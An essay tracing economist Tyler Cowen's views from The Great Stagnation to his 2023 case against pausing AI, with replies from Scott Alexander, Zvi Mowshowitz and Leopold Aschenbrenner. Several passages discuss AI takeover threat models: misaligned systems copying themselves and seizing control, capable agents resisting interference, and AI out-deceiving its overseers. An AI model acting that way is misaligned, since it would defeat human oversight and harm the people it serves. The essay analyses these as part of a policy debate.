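# How Tyler Cowen moved from The Great Stagnation to optimism about AI

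## 2011 to 2022: the stagnation thesis and Cowen's early views on AI

Tyler Cowen, born in 1962, is an American economist at George Mason University. He has written the blog Marginal Revolution with the economist Alex Tabarrok since 2003, and he hosts an interview podcast, Conversations with Tyler. In 2011 he argued that innovation in rich countries had slowed markedly since about 1973. By 2023 he believed that AI would transform the world and that its developers should continue their work, though he expected it to add only about half a percentage point to annual economic growth.

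### The Great Stagnation

Cowen published *The Great Stagnation* (2011) as a four-dollar e-book of about 15,000 words. He argued that the American economy had grown for centuries on "low-hanging fruit", gains that came easily and could come only once. Settlers had free land. Inventors working between roughly 1880 and 1940 turned older science into electric power, cars and refrigeration. Schools took in large numbers of bright children who would earlier have had little education. Cowen gave figures for the growth in schooling, which the economist David Henderson repeated at Econlib (2011): in 1900 only 6.4 per cent of Americans of high-school age graduated, against a peak of 80 per cent in the late 1960s and about 74 per cent more recently. College attendance rose from a quarter of one per cent to 40 per cent.

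The main evidence was median household income. In a New York Times column, *Innovation Is Doing Little for Incomes* (2011), Cowen reported that this income, adjusted for inflation, more than doubled from 1947 to 1973 but rose only 22 per cent from 1973 to 2004. Annual growth fell from about 2.7 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. He calculated that if the earlier pace had held, the median family would have been earning more than $90,000 by 2011 instead of around $50,000.

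Incomes depend on productivity. Economists often use growth in total factor productivity, the growth in output that more labour and capital do not explain, as a rough measure of innovation. Small changes in growth rates matter a great deal because they compound. An economy of size 100 that grows 2 per cent a year reaches 181 after thirty years, whereas at 1 per cent it reaches 135, a quarter less. Pethokoukis (2023), in *(Un)Happy 50th Anniversary of the Great Stagnation!*, cites a calculation by Jason Furman, an economic adviser to President Obama, that incomes in 2013 would have been 58 per cent higher if American productivity had kept growing after 1973 as it had in the previous 25 years. A yearly shortfall of little more than one percentage point produces this gap.

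Cowen's own productivity figures were bleaker. In a 2011 debate excerpted in Worth magazine, he said Americans were generating new ideas at about a sixth of the rate of the 1920s and 1930s. Productivity growth had picked up to 2.8 per cent a year in the late 1990s and 3.8 per cent in the early 2000s, which counted against his argument. He replied that median incomes had not followed, and that much of measured output was of doubtful value. For example, statisticians value government services at cost, so a bigger government adds to GDP whether or not it serves people better.

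The internet was the obvious candidate for a new source of growth. Cowen thought it had done a lot for curious people but rather little for household incomes, because much of what it offered was free and its largest companies employed few workers. Ezra Klein (2011), in a review of *The Great Stagnation*, noted that programming Facebook takes far fewer people than building cars did.

Critics answered that this was a fault in the statistics. People gain from a free encyclopaedia, but GDP barely changes. In a review published by the Cato Institute, Henderson argued that such a large unmeasured benefit was hard to reconcile with the subtitle's claim that America "Got Sick". Critics also argued that if the official price index misses improvements in quality, it overstates inflation and understates real income. According to a February 2011 post at Econlib, an error of 1.3 points a year would leave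 real income 68 per cent higher after forty years than the official figures show.

Cowen had a good reply to the second complaint. The index also missed improvements before 1973, probably more of them, because cars, antibiotics and household appliances were spreading then. An error of the same size in both periods cannot explain a slowdown between them. To account for the whole slowdown in median income, the error would have had to grow by about two points a year after 1973. The Boskin Commission, a panel of economists that reviewed the index in the 1990s, estimated the total error at little more than one point a year.

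A further objection in the Econlib post was that new inventions are worth little until decades of tinkering make them useful, so the later period might contain more hidden progress than the earlier one. Cowen replied in the comments that for cars and most of the century's other great inventions, most of the tinkering and spread had also happened before 1973.

His reply on free digital goods was weaker. In the 2011 Marginal Revolution post *Median-itis and The Great Stagnation*, he pointed out that the median American did not own a Kindle, and that the big recent gains had gone to people who consume unusual amounts of information. That was fair in 2011, but smartphones have since reached most households, and in 2022 Works in Progress' *There was no great stagnation* revived the objection on that ground.

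Other critics accepted the income figures but disputed their cause. The blog Asymptosis, in *It's Not the Innovation, It's the Distribution*, cited figures from the social scientist Lane Kenworthy. GDP per family grew 2.6 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 and 1.7 per cent from then until 2007, while the growth of median family income fell from 2.7 to 0.7 per cent. Growth in GDP per family therefore slowed by 0.9 percentage points and growth in median family income by 2.0, so more than half of the median family's slowdown came from falling behind the average. Slower innovation does not obviously explain that part. Cowen defended his thesis by saying that it concerned the living standard of the average household, and that the total amount of innovation "remains quite high" but no longer spreads its benefits as widely. This concession means that a run of impressive inventions would not, by itself,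 show that the stagnation was over.

From the start, Cowen expected the stagnation to end. The book's subtitle ends with the promise that America "Will (Eventually) Feel Better", and in the *Median-itis* post he objected to being called a pessimist, since he thought the technological plateau "won't last forever". He hoped that China and India would add inventors and customers, and that the internet would bring more people into science. His main proposal, as the reviewer for Reason noted, was to raise the social status of scientists. On the podcast EconTalk, in *Tyler Cowen on the Great Stagnation* (2011), he said he expected growth to improve once new areas of research began to pay off. Klein found this forecast the least convincing part of the book, "little more than a loose assertion". When Cowen announced a recovery ten years later, he was not reversing his position, because he had already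 predicted one in 2011, though without a date and without much explanation of how it would happen.

### Intelligent machines and the case for growth

In the sequel, *Average Is Over* (2013), Cowen predicted that intelligent machines would help revive the American economy but also split its workforce. A well-educated minority who worked well with the machines would become rich. Most other people's earnings would stagnate or fall, and they would get by on cheap goods and housing.

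Cowen modeled the winners on players of freestyle chess, who may consult computers and one another during a game. A chess program searches far more positions than any person can, so the human partner's job is to choose between the suggestions of different programs and to notice when a program has misjudged a position. This skill is different from playing chess well, and a modest player who has it can beat a grandmaster who keeps overruling the machine. Cowen expected the pay of doctors, managers and lawyers to depend likewise on whether their skills added something to the computer's. But the analogy may describe only a phase. Chess programs kept improving until a human partner added very little, and the book's prediction about wages depends on that not happening across most other work.

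In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) Cowen turned to what a society should aim for. He explained his argument to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, in an interview published by Conversations with Tyler as *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments*. The argument begins with the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a benefit for each year it lies in the future. Discounting makes sense for a company's cash flow, but if human welfare is discounted at 5 or 7 per cent a year, a nickel today can outweigh the survival of the whole world some centuries from now. Cowen thinks this is absurd and concludes that the welfare of future people should count in full.

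Growth then becomes enormously valuable because it compounds. Cowen saw a well-run modern economy as the closest real equivalent to the economist Frank Knight's Crusonia plant, an imaginary crop that keeps growing forever without tending. An extra percentage point of growth a year for a century makes people about 2.7 times as rich as they would otherwise be, and a gain that large makes the usual disputes over which policy helps whom much less important. His rule was therefore to maximise the rate of sustainable growth within limits set by human rights.

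The book also addresses the worry that nobody can trace the distant effects of any action. Cowen argues that people should still act, and that they should pursue benefits that are large relative to this uncertainty. Growth is the largest such benefit he can find.

The word "sustainable" covers the risk of catastrophe, and the second of the book's three leading questions is how to make civilisation more stable. If future people count in full, a disaster that prevents them from ever living is about the worst thing that can happen, and many readers of the same argument have concluded that preventing disaster should come before growth. Cowen did not go that far, partly because he expected humanity's future to be fairly short. When Wiblin asked how many people might live in the future, Cowen's best guess was some 10 billion at a time "for centuries, but not lasting for 50,000 years". If the future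 is that short, an early end would prevent fewer lives, and there is more reason to improve the centuries that remain.

### The claim that the stagnation was ending

By May 2021 Cowen was saying that the recovery had begun. In a TED interview, *The end of our 50-year stagnation* (2021), he argued that the changes of the previous half-century, including the internet, had not really transformed how people live, but that new breakthroughs in science and medicine were now starting an era of meaningful innovation.

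Cowen had relied on incomes and productivity in 2011, but now he pointed to discoveries. Productivity did jump in late 2020 and early 2021, but the economists Robert Gordon and Hassan Sayed, whose paper Pethokoukis summarises, traced the whole jump to businesses whose staff could work from home. After smoothing out the business cycle, they found that productivity grew by 1.4 per cent a year from 2005 to 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the slow years from 1973 to 1995. By the measures in his own book, then, Cowen was early. He may still have been right about the science, since a new drug or technique can take many years to raise incomes.

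### AI risk before GPT-4

Most of the argument about AI risk depends on three terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though writers set different thresholds for it. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A pause is a halt or slowdown in developing the most capable AI systems, whether by law, treaty or agreement among companies.

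Cowen's first worry was about war. In *What If Our Technology Turns Against Us?*, a Bloomberg column from shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he welcomed the end of technological stagnation but warned that armies eventually use every important technology. He allowed that fear of an AGI with a will of its own "may be a valid concern", but he expected weaker systems in human hands to do harm much sooner. "40% of Skynet will be plenty dangerous", he wrote, referring to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He saw no point in calling for a stop because China and Russia would carry on regardless, and he thought the United States had to stay ahead of them.

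After President Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on alert later that month, Cowen compared the two dangers in Marginal Revolution's *Are nuclear weapons or Rogue AI the more dangerous risk?* (2022). He judged nuclear war the greater risk "by far", because nuclear weapons already exist and work, and using them requires no further invention. Rogue AI, he wrote, made his head hurt. The subject was complicated, people had a poor record of predicting the future, and he took no particular technological advance for granted. These are reasons to be unsure about AI more than reasons to think it safe, and the post offers little beyond them.

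He said much more in an online talk for the University of St Andrews, *The Philosophy of Effective Altruism* (2022). He gave it on 15 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT and three months before GPT-4. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and part of it works on existential risk. Cowen praised the movement's charity work and its talented young members but thought it overemphasized existential risk.

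Cowen told the audience that he was at least fifty times more worried about nuclear war than were some of the effective altruists who worried most about AGI. He granted that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but thought it would set civilisation back by millennia and leave people unable to deflect an asteroid. He considered the danger in any single year very small, but it accumulates over time. A yearly chance of one in a thousand, for example, comes to 63 per cent over a thousand years. He inferred that the world as we know it would probably not last a thousand years, and that hopes of settling the galaxy in thirty thousand should therefore have little influence on present decisions. A small yearly chance of an AI catastrophe would accumulate in the same way, so the argument cannot show which danger is larger. To rank them, Cowen relied on his judgement that nuclear weapons are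 the more certain threat.

Cowen said of AI that he could "see the case for just stopping it" if someone had a magic wand that worked on every country at once. But he said the United Nations was powerless and China was building AI too, so the choice was whether America or China came first. He wanted America to win and therefore favoured going "full steam ahead". His case at this point rested almost entirely on the impossibility of a worldwide pause, and hardly at all on AI being safe, so a workable treaty with China would have removed most of it. He made his broader argument, that nobody can foresee where such a technology leads, in an essay of March 2023.

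Cowen also doubted alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. He argued that even if researchers succeeded with 97 per cent of systems, the remaining 3 per cent could copy themselves and take over if they were powerful enough. He did not argue for the assumption behind this example, that the well-behaved systems could not hold the others in check. If the assumption is right, it supports the people he was disagreeing with, because it would be strange to build AI at full speed if a 3 per cent failure rate could make it deadly, whichever country gets there first. Cowen even suspected that alignment researchers had made AI riskier on balance, by getting everyone to think about the ways it could do terrible things.

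## March 2023: why Cowen gave little weight to predictions of AI catastrophe

Cowen explained his position on AI catastrophe in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), an essay posted on Marginal Revolution in late March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The essay argues that America should go ahead with AI because the old stability is ending anyway. It also argues that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, so predictions of catastrophe deserve little weight. The Free Press, an online magazine, reprinted the essay in May.

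### The argument about prediction

Cowen's reasoning about prediction has five steps:

1. Nearly all living Americans have spent their lives without truly radical technological change. This is the thesis of *The Great Stagnation*, extended from incomes to the whole experience of a generation.
2. AI ends that period, because it is a transformational technology.
3. Nobody can foresee the medium- or long-term results of such a technology. People at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had little idea what would follow, and the same goes for fire. Short-term forecasts are possible, though imperfect.
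4. Every specific scenario for AI is therefore unlikely, including those in which it destroys humanity. Cowen calls this position "radical agnosticism" and recommends it in place of arguing with pessimists on their own terms.
5. Long argument about the future makes people too pessimistic. Destruction is easy to describe, whereas it is hard to describe how a changed society would hold together, so the future looks darker the longer someone reasons about it from scratch.

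The last step draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets and other social orders grow out of many separate decisions that no single mind could plan. A Londoner in 1700 could easily have imagined the city starving if most farm workers left the land, but nobody then could have explained how tractors, fertiliser and refrigerated ships would feed a far larger city. So failing to see how things will work out is weak evidence that they won't. This is a good answer to people who are pessimistic only because they cannot imagine a happy ending, but not to someone who points to a particular fault. For example, an engineer can warn that a reactor design is likely to melt down without having a view on the future of energy.

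Cowen needs his historical examples to show that the results of past technologies were both unforeseeable and good on balance. He grants that the printing press helped to bring about Europe's wars of religion and spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, but he would still choose it "in a heartbeat". Only the claim that the results were good gives a reason to expect safety, and the sample behind it is biased, because nobody would be left to list a technology that had killed everyone.

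Cowen does not stay agnostic himself. He predicts in the same essay that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. Three months earlier, he had told his St Andrews audience that the world as we know it would probably not last a thousand years. He later signed a statement, discussed on a Cato Institute podcast, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. All three are forecasts of a broad outcome without a detailed scenario. If such forecasts are acceptable, then "AI may well end in catastrophe" is also acceptable in form, and Cowen has to dispute it on its merits.

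In the essay, Cowen supports work on alignment as a way of improving AI, like any other technology, and says he has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme. He had been less friendly to alignment researchers in December, when he suspected that they had made AI riskier.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He accused Cowen of arguing that because the situation is completely uncertain, "it'll be fine". He asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would have any idea what it was going to do, and that uncertainty wouldn't be reassuring.

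Alexander then considered three ways Cowen might argue from uncertainty to safety. One relies on base rates, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. About a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture have not killed humanity, which suggests a rate near zero. But Alexander said that a more intelligent human species has arisen from an older one about a dozen times, and the older one disappeared each time, which suggests a rate near 100 per cent. This comparison is also loose, because no species deliberately built its successor. Alexander argued that somebody has to justify choosing one comparison over the other, and that Cowen had not.

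Another way is to treat extinction as one possibility among many. The starship might carry scientists, missionaries, traders who need uranium, or nobody at all. If someone lists a hundred such stories and the aliens kill everyone in only one, the danger seems to be 1 per cent. Adding another hundred stories in which humanity survives would halve that estimate. Alexander objected that the stories are not equally likely or equally specific.

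Cowen's claim that each specific scenario is unlikely is consistent with either a high or a low total risk of catastrophe. Suppose there are 100 possible scenarios with a 1 per cent chance each. If 40 of them end in catastrophe, the total risk is 40 per cent. If only two do, it is 2 per cent.

The last way is to assume that a danger is zero until someone proves it. Alexander compared this to early 2020, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. It did spread, but nobody had yet done the study. He argued that people still have to make a best guess when proof is missing. In 2023, his own guess was a 33 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction. He complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33 per cent, 5 per cent or 1 per cent.

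Cowen has a better argument available than any of these. How anyone divides the future into scenarios is arbitrary, so counting them gives almost no information. The share of bad scenarios can change even when nothing about the world does. Merging the 40 bad scenarios into 4 broad ones and splitting the 60 good ones into 600 makes 4 out of 604 bad, or less than 1 per cent. Splitting the bad ones into 400 and merging the good ones into 6 raises the share to more than 98 per cent.

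One of Alexander's own rules has the same problem. He says that a statement we know nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should get a probability of 50 per cent. But if greeblic were one of ten colours, the rule would give each colour 50 per cent, for a total of 500 per cent, so ignorance alone is not enough to set a probability, whether alarming or comforting.

This supports agnosticism but not Cowen's lack of concern, because an unknown risk may be large. To conclude that the risk is low, he needs a separate reason to think AI is safe. Suppose a pessimist's model puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent and a listener thinks the model has an even chance of being right. If the listener would otherwise have said 1 per cent, the combined estimate is half of 90 plus half of 1, or about 45 per cent. If the listener would otherwise have said 50 per cent, it is 70 per cent. Even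 someone who gives the model a one-in-ten chance of being right, and would otherwise say 1 per cent, ends up at about 10 per cent. Doubt about the model therefore leads to a low estimate only for people who distrust it heavily and already had grounds for thinking AI safe.

Cowen prefers to call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, the economist who devised the Crusonia plant. The term covers cases in which nobody has a sound basis for calculating a probability. An airline can estimate its accident rate per take-off from long experience, but it has no such basis for predicting the state of its industry in thirty years. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought that much of the quarrel over AI came from different habits in handling this kind of uncertainty. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) he advised people who fear catastrophe to leave out the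 percentage and say, for example, that they can see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive. A listener might take that to mean 10 per cent or 90, depending on how far they trust such reasoning, and the two could then discuss the reasons. Cowen advises against arguing on the pessimists' terms, which rules out this discussion too.

Knightian uncertainty does not favour boldness either. One common rule for making decisions without probabilities is to compare the worst plausible result of each option, and few results are worse than extinction. Cowen could answer that holding back could also have terrible results, but that is an argument about policy, not about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

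### Mowshowitz's reply on control

Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, answered the essay paragraph by paragraph the same week. He agreed with Cowen about nearly every other technology and considered GPT-4 itself safe enough. He questioned whether Americans had really lived without radical change, since they had gone from rotary telephones to the internet in his own lifetime. This matters little to their disagreement, because both men expected AI to bring radical change. They disagreed about AI that is more capable than people.

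Mowshowitz argued that AI will not remain only a tool like fire or the printing press, which add to what people can do but leave people to decide how to use them. A system that thinks better and faster than people and can copy itself could make those decisions too. Somebody will give such a system an ambitious goal, and controlling resources and stopping others from interfering help with almost any ambitious goal, so a system that is able to take control has a reason to do so. In *AI #8* (2023), an April issue of his newsletter, Mowshowitz added that AIs would not need to be far more powerful than people to take control of the future, "merely more powerful".

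Mowshowitz thought this forecast needed no detailed scenario. A spectator can expect a grandmaster to beat a beginner without predicting the moves. He applied the same reasoning to Cowen's example of fire. No early human could have predicted steel mills, but a good observer might have guessed that humans would master more of nature and destroy much of what other animals needed. He cited the Greek myth of Prometheus, in which the gods keep fire from humans because they fear humans will displace them. The myth arose long after humans began using fire, so it is not evidence that anyone foresaw this at the time, but it does show that a broad forecast can still be informative.

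Mowshowitz's final claim was that most possible outcomes are bad by human values. He argued that the Earth suits people because they have shaped it, with no rival intelligence working against them. If Cowen took radical agnosticism seriously, he would have to consider all the ways matter could be arranged and all the values an advanced mind could hold. Very few of them include anything people care about, so Mowshowitz saw complete ignorance about the future as a reason for alarm. He did not claim to be 99 per cent sure of disaster, but he rejected the phrase "distant possibility".

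This last claim is the weakest because it also relies on counting possibilities. Companies train AI systems on human writing and try to correct the ones that behave badly, rather than picking them at random from all possible minds. Counting possible minds cannot answer the technical alignment question that matters, which is whether this training shapes a system's real goals or only its visible behaviour.

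The claim that AI is more than a tool was also open to dispute in early 2023. Further or Alternatively's *AI risks* (2023), a blog post of 30 March, divided dangerous things into those that do harm by themselves, such as hippos and smallpox, and those that do so only in human hands, such as knives. It argued that computers had improved enormously at chess, drawing and conversation but had never resisted being switched off, so they seemed to be very sharp knives. But those programs mostly waited for a person to type something. By mid-April AutoGPT, a program that had GPT-4 set itself tasks and carry them out, had more stars on the code-sharing site GitHub than PyTorch, a standard tool for building AI. AutoGPT was unreliable on hard tasks, but its popularity supported Mowshowitz's prediction that people would turn these systems into agents as soon as they could.

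Another objection is that a more powerful AI would not necessarily try to take control. In the discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, one participant pointed out that war is rarely the normal state of affairs in social scientists' models, even between parties with unequal power and different aims. Fighting harms both sides, so both usually do better by making a deal. This is a serious reason to doubt that a stronger AI would attack by default. It is less reassuring about who would control the future, because the terms of a deal depend on what each side could win in a fight, and people facing a much stronger AI might keep very little.

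To reject Mowshowitz's conclusion, Cowen would have to deny at least one of his premises:

- Companies will build AI that is more capable than people.
- Such AI will pursue goals and not merely wait for instructions.
- Agents that are more capable tend to take control from those that are less capable.
- A future under the control of AI would probably be bad by human values.

Cowen did not say in the essay which of these premises is false. He had come close to granting the one about control in December, with his example of the unaligned 3 per cent. That left the premises that AI will become so capable and so independent, and in March he argued against neither. He relied instead on his general view that nobody can make forecasts of this kind.

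### What Cowen wrote back

Cowen answered Alexander on 30 March in a few paragraphs of *Thursday assorted links* (2023), one of his regular reading lists. He said he was a big fan of Alexander's but called the post "a gross misrepresentation of what I wrote". On policy, he complained that Alexander had ignored China and the fact that AI development was going ahead anyway. On prediction, he said that Alexander had a narrow idea of rationality, left out Hayek and Knightian uncertainty, did not engage with historical reasoning and overlooked the negative bias of long treatments of the subject. He added that many good arguments do not fit the categories of LessWrong, the online forum where much of the debate about AI risk took place.

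Cowen was right that he had never written that everything would be fine. He had expected great upheaval, and much of his case for going ahead with AI did not depend on it being safe. But he had also told readers that the risk of catastrophe "should not impress you very much", and his reply gave no further reason to believe this. Hayek and Knight explain why a forecast may be worthless, but not why the danger should be small. Alexander told his readers in *Open Thread 270* that he had responded in turn.

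The same list of links included praise for Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI who later worked at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner had debated Cowen in person at an Emergent Ventures conference, and he published his side in April as *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. He agreed that no specific scenario deserved much weight, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 per cent over twenty years. But he pointed out that Cowen had been just as agnostic a year earlier about whether AGI might arrive soon, and had since had to change his mind. Some people, including the OpenAI researchers who went on to found Anthropic, had correctly predicted the rapid progress, and many of them were worried about controlling AI. Their record is a real problem for the claim that nobody can see ahead, although they had predicted what AI systems would be able to do, which is easier to extrapolate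 than how a society full of them will turn out.

Cowen and Mowshowitz argued in writing, and there is no record of a public debate between them. Both discussed AI risk with Russ Roberts on EconTalk, but in separate episodes. Cowen mostly answered Mowshowitz with a challenge to all the pessimists.

### The request for a formal model

In April 2023 Cowen asked GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper in a science journal that used a formal model to show that the risk from AGI was fairly high. *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023) reproduces the response. GPT-4 offered a report on malicious uses of AI, which had no such model, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which was not a journal article. Cowen concluded that no such paper existed. He noted that he had never seen Alexander or Mowshowitz cite one either, though they cited sources heavily on other subjects. He thought that if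 the chance of catastrophe were 99 per cent, or even 30, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanism. He urged people to write such a paper and, if journals rejected it, to post it online with the referees' reports. He conceded that none of this showed the claims of extreme risk to be wrong.

He repeated the challenge on EconTalk in May. The episode summary in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) says that the worriers need to make a more convincing case. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes his comparison of AGI with Covid and climate change, where people can inspect the models, argue about the assumptions and test the results against data. He said that twenty years of serious discussion about AGI had not produced "a single model".

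Some people who worried about AI thought Cowen had a point. The LessWrong post *Where's the foom?* (2023) ("foom" is the forum's slang for a sudden leap in AI capability) listed three papers that people had sent in answer to him: *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Its author did not think they met his request, and thought he was right to ask why nobody had written such a paper after millions of words on the subject. Other people pointed to existing models of AI progress, but those estimate when AGI will arrive or how fast it will improve, not whether people will keep control of it.

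One approach that does address control breaks catastrophe into stages and multiplies their probabilities. Developers must build very capable AI, it must be misaligned, it must do damage after release, and the damage must be beyond repair. This makes the assumptions visible, as Cowen wanted, but the probabilities are still judgements. If each stage has a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is about 6 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is 41 per cent. Mowshowitz's own attempt at a structured case, which he announced in *AI #14* (2023), was a set of four contest essays, not a formal model. One of the essays listed the points the disagreement depends on. Another reader built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI becomes better at deception than people are at oversight. According to its author, Cowen agreed that it was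 cool but not actual evidence.

A better model was hard to produce. In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos had a theory from which to calculate whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. A commenter on *Where's the foom?* observed that no comparable science of intelligence exists. The post's author replied that the physicists had not modelled everything about the bomb either, and that a model of one central step would be a start. A commenter on *Tyler Cowen's challenge* doubted that even this would persuade Cowen. The commenter argued that ten million years ago nobody could have built a model, tested against data, to show that the descendants of chimpanzees would endanger the descendants of ground sloths. They lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee in a fight. The danger came from weapons and other inventions that had no precedent in the data.

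Cowen's request for a model also fits badly with his own agnosticism. If nobody can foresee the results of a radical technology, no model can show that the risk is high, and the lack of one is very weak evidence about the risk. Another commenter on the same post rejected the whole project because the paths AI might open were too uncertain. Cowen could still say that building a model would at least force the pessimists to state their assumptions, which is fair to ask of people who predict the end of the world. But he did not ask for a refereed model from those who, like him, expected AI to do more good than harm.

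## 2023 to 2026: the case against a pause and the challenge to bet on catastrophe

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter that tens of thousands of people signed, including many AI researchers. Prasad and Welch's *AI Race* quotes the letter's central demand, that all AI labs "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. In his essay that month, Cowen gave the opposite advice, writing that "we should take the plunge". He argued that there was little to gain from stopping and a lot to lose.

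### The case for going ahead

AI was ending the long technological lull, and Cowen thought that American global dominance, which had kept Americans safe, might end too, depending on events in Ukraine and Taiwan. A pause therefore could not preserve the old stability. He expected readers to ask whether they would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answered that people would face radical uncertainty anyway, so they should ask whether they "at least get something for [their] trouble".

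Mowshowitz agreed that the old stability was over and had no hope of preventing GPT-5. But he would not board a plane that he was only 90 per cent sure could land. If everyone had to board some plane eventually, he would work on air safety first or build a different plane. Cowen's argument rules out halting AI development forever, which the open letter had not asked for, but it does not show that going ahead now is better than going ahead in a few years.

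To do that, Cowen needed to show that waiting achieves nothing, and he tried within days. In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, Cowen (2023) argued that a delay would accomplish very little while politicising AI, damaging national security and perhaps driving talent out of innovative American companies. He thought even a voluntary pause would attract regulators and Congress. He asked what proof would allow work to resume, and feared that politicians would extend the delay indefinitely. The question was fair, since a pause of "at least" six months has no upper limit.

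Cowen also expected immense benefits from cheaper intelligence, including help with other existential risks. These benefits count heavily against a long pause but hardly at all against a short one. Suppose the other existential risks total one in a thousand a year and AI would remove them all. A six-month delay would then add 0.05 percentage points to the chance of disaster, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by even a tenth of a point. A delay of a century would add almost 10 points. The economic cost of a short delay is also small. On Cowen's forecast that AI will add half a percentage point to yearly growth, getting it six months later would leave output about a quarter of one per cent lower. His case therefore depends mostly on a short pause becoming a long one, or on China using the time to overtake America.

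Cowen thought AI could prolong American dominance a little, and that waiting might produce a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. Mowshowitz replied that a race with China does not change how dangerous AI is. He gave a hypothetical example, without endorsing its figures, in which the chance that everyone dies is 50 per cent if America builds AGI quickly and 75 per cent if China builds it. In that case, he said, America might have to go first, but it should do so with a heavy heart and without treating the 50 per cent risk as nearly zero.

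Even on those figures, hurrying is not clearly right. Suppose that slowing down would cut the American risk from 50 to 30 per cent but give China a one-in-five chance of getting there first. The overall risk would fall to 39 per cent. If China's chance were one in two, the overall risk would be 52.5 per cent, and America would do slightly better by hurrying. The choice therefore depends on how much safer a delay would make American AI and how much of its lead America would lose. Cowen estimated neither. Mowshowitz thought America would lose little of its lead, because he doubted that China could do much more than imitate American work.

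An agreement with China would avoid the dilemma, but Cowen still saw no prospect of one, since governments could not even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. Mowshowitz answered that this attitude would make the race faster and less safe. Arms control is an obvious counterexample to Cowen's list, since America and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals substantially. Aschenbrenner explained why AI might be different. Each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. But if today's leading AI companies stopped, better chips and algorithms would make it cheaper every year for someone else to overtake them. This argument is stronger than Cowen's, and it implies that a lasting agreement would have to cover chips and research as well as the largest training runs.

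Finally, Cowen asked what kind of civilisation turns away from more intelligence, and suggested that one with so little confidence might perish with or without AI. Mowshowitz answered the question with "The kind of civilization that wants to survive". He would gladly make people or their children more intelligent, but he objected to building alien minds that nobody knew how to control.

### Aschenbrenner's third course

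Aschenbrenner accepted much of Cowen's case. He wanted America to beat China, and he thought a six-month pause would do little good because companies would spend the time preparing a bigger training run and alignment research was too weak to make use of the extra months. He also thought existing models were not yet dangerous enough to justify a pause, and he feared that a false alarm would make people less likely to heed a later warning.

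But he thought AGI would be the most powerful weapon ever made, equivalent to 100 million of the world's best researchers working on a bioweapon. He argued that a country must be certain its nuclear weapons obey orders, and that nobody had a convincing plan for making AGI as reliable. He compared the debate to the one over Covid, in which some people wanted endless lockdowns and others wanted to let the virus spread. He thought the better policy was to develop vaccines as fast as possible and take moderate precautions in the meantime. Cowen had said during the pandemic that letting the virus spread was unrealistic.

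For AI, Aschenbrenner proposed an alignment programme on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American government's 2020 vaccine effort. It would spend billions of dollars, which could be private money, and recruit the best machine learning researchers. Independent auditors would test powerful models before release, and could also check whether companies were protecting their models from spies. Companies would promise in advance to hold back any model that could do catastrophic damage, for example by building bioweapons or by surviving and spreading on its own, until it passed safety checks.

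Cowen had already funded alignment work, so he and Aschenbrenner differed mainly over its scale and urgency. Aschenbrenner's plan is more specific than anything in Cowen's essay, and it addresses the complaint that a pause wastes time. The plan runs into trouble if a model keeps failing its checks while China catches up. Aschenbrenner accepted that a temporary pause might then be necessary, which brings back the choice he had hoped to avoid.

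On EconTalk in May 2023, Cowen added that the worriers were too willing to reduce freedom and give the state more power over a risk that was far from certain. The complaint applies best to a worldwide ban, which governments could enforce only by monitoring chips and data centres, and hardly at all to voluntary audits. Aschenbrenner also distrusted the regulators of the time. An AI race can also increase the state's power, because a government that regards AI as its most important weapon will want to control it.

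### The challenge to short the market

Cowen suspects that many worriers do not quite believe their own forecasts, because they do not invest accordingly. He challenges them to short the market. An investor who shorts a share borrows it, sells it and buys it back later to return it, and profits if the price has fallen.

Bets had already come up in April 2023, when Aschenbrenner mentioned that many of the worriers he knew had made money by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Cowen set out his challenge in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, an October 2024 post on Marginal Revolution. Worriers had told him that nobody can short the apocalypse. He replied that things would visibly deteriorate beforehand, so they could short some markets, or buy investments that gain when prices swing wildly, and give the profits to the poor in Somalia while there was still time.

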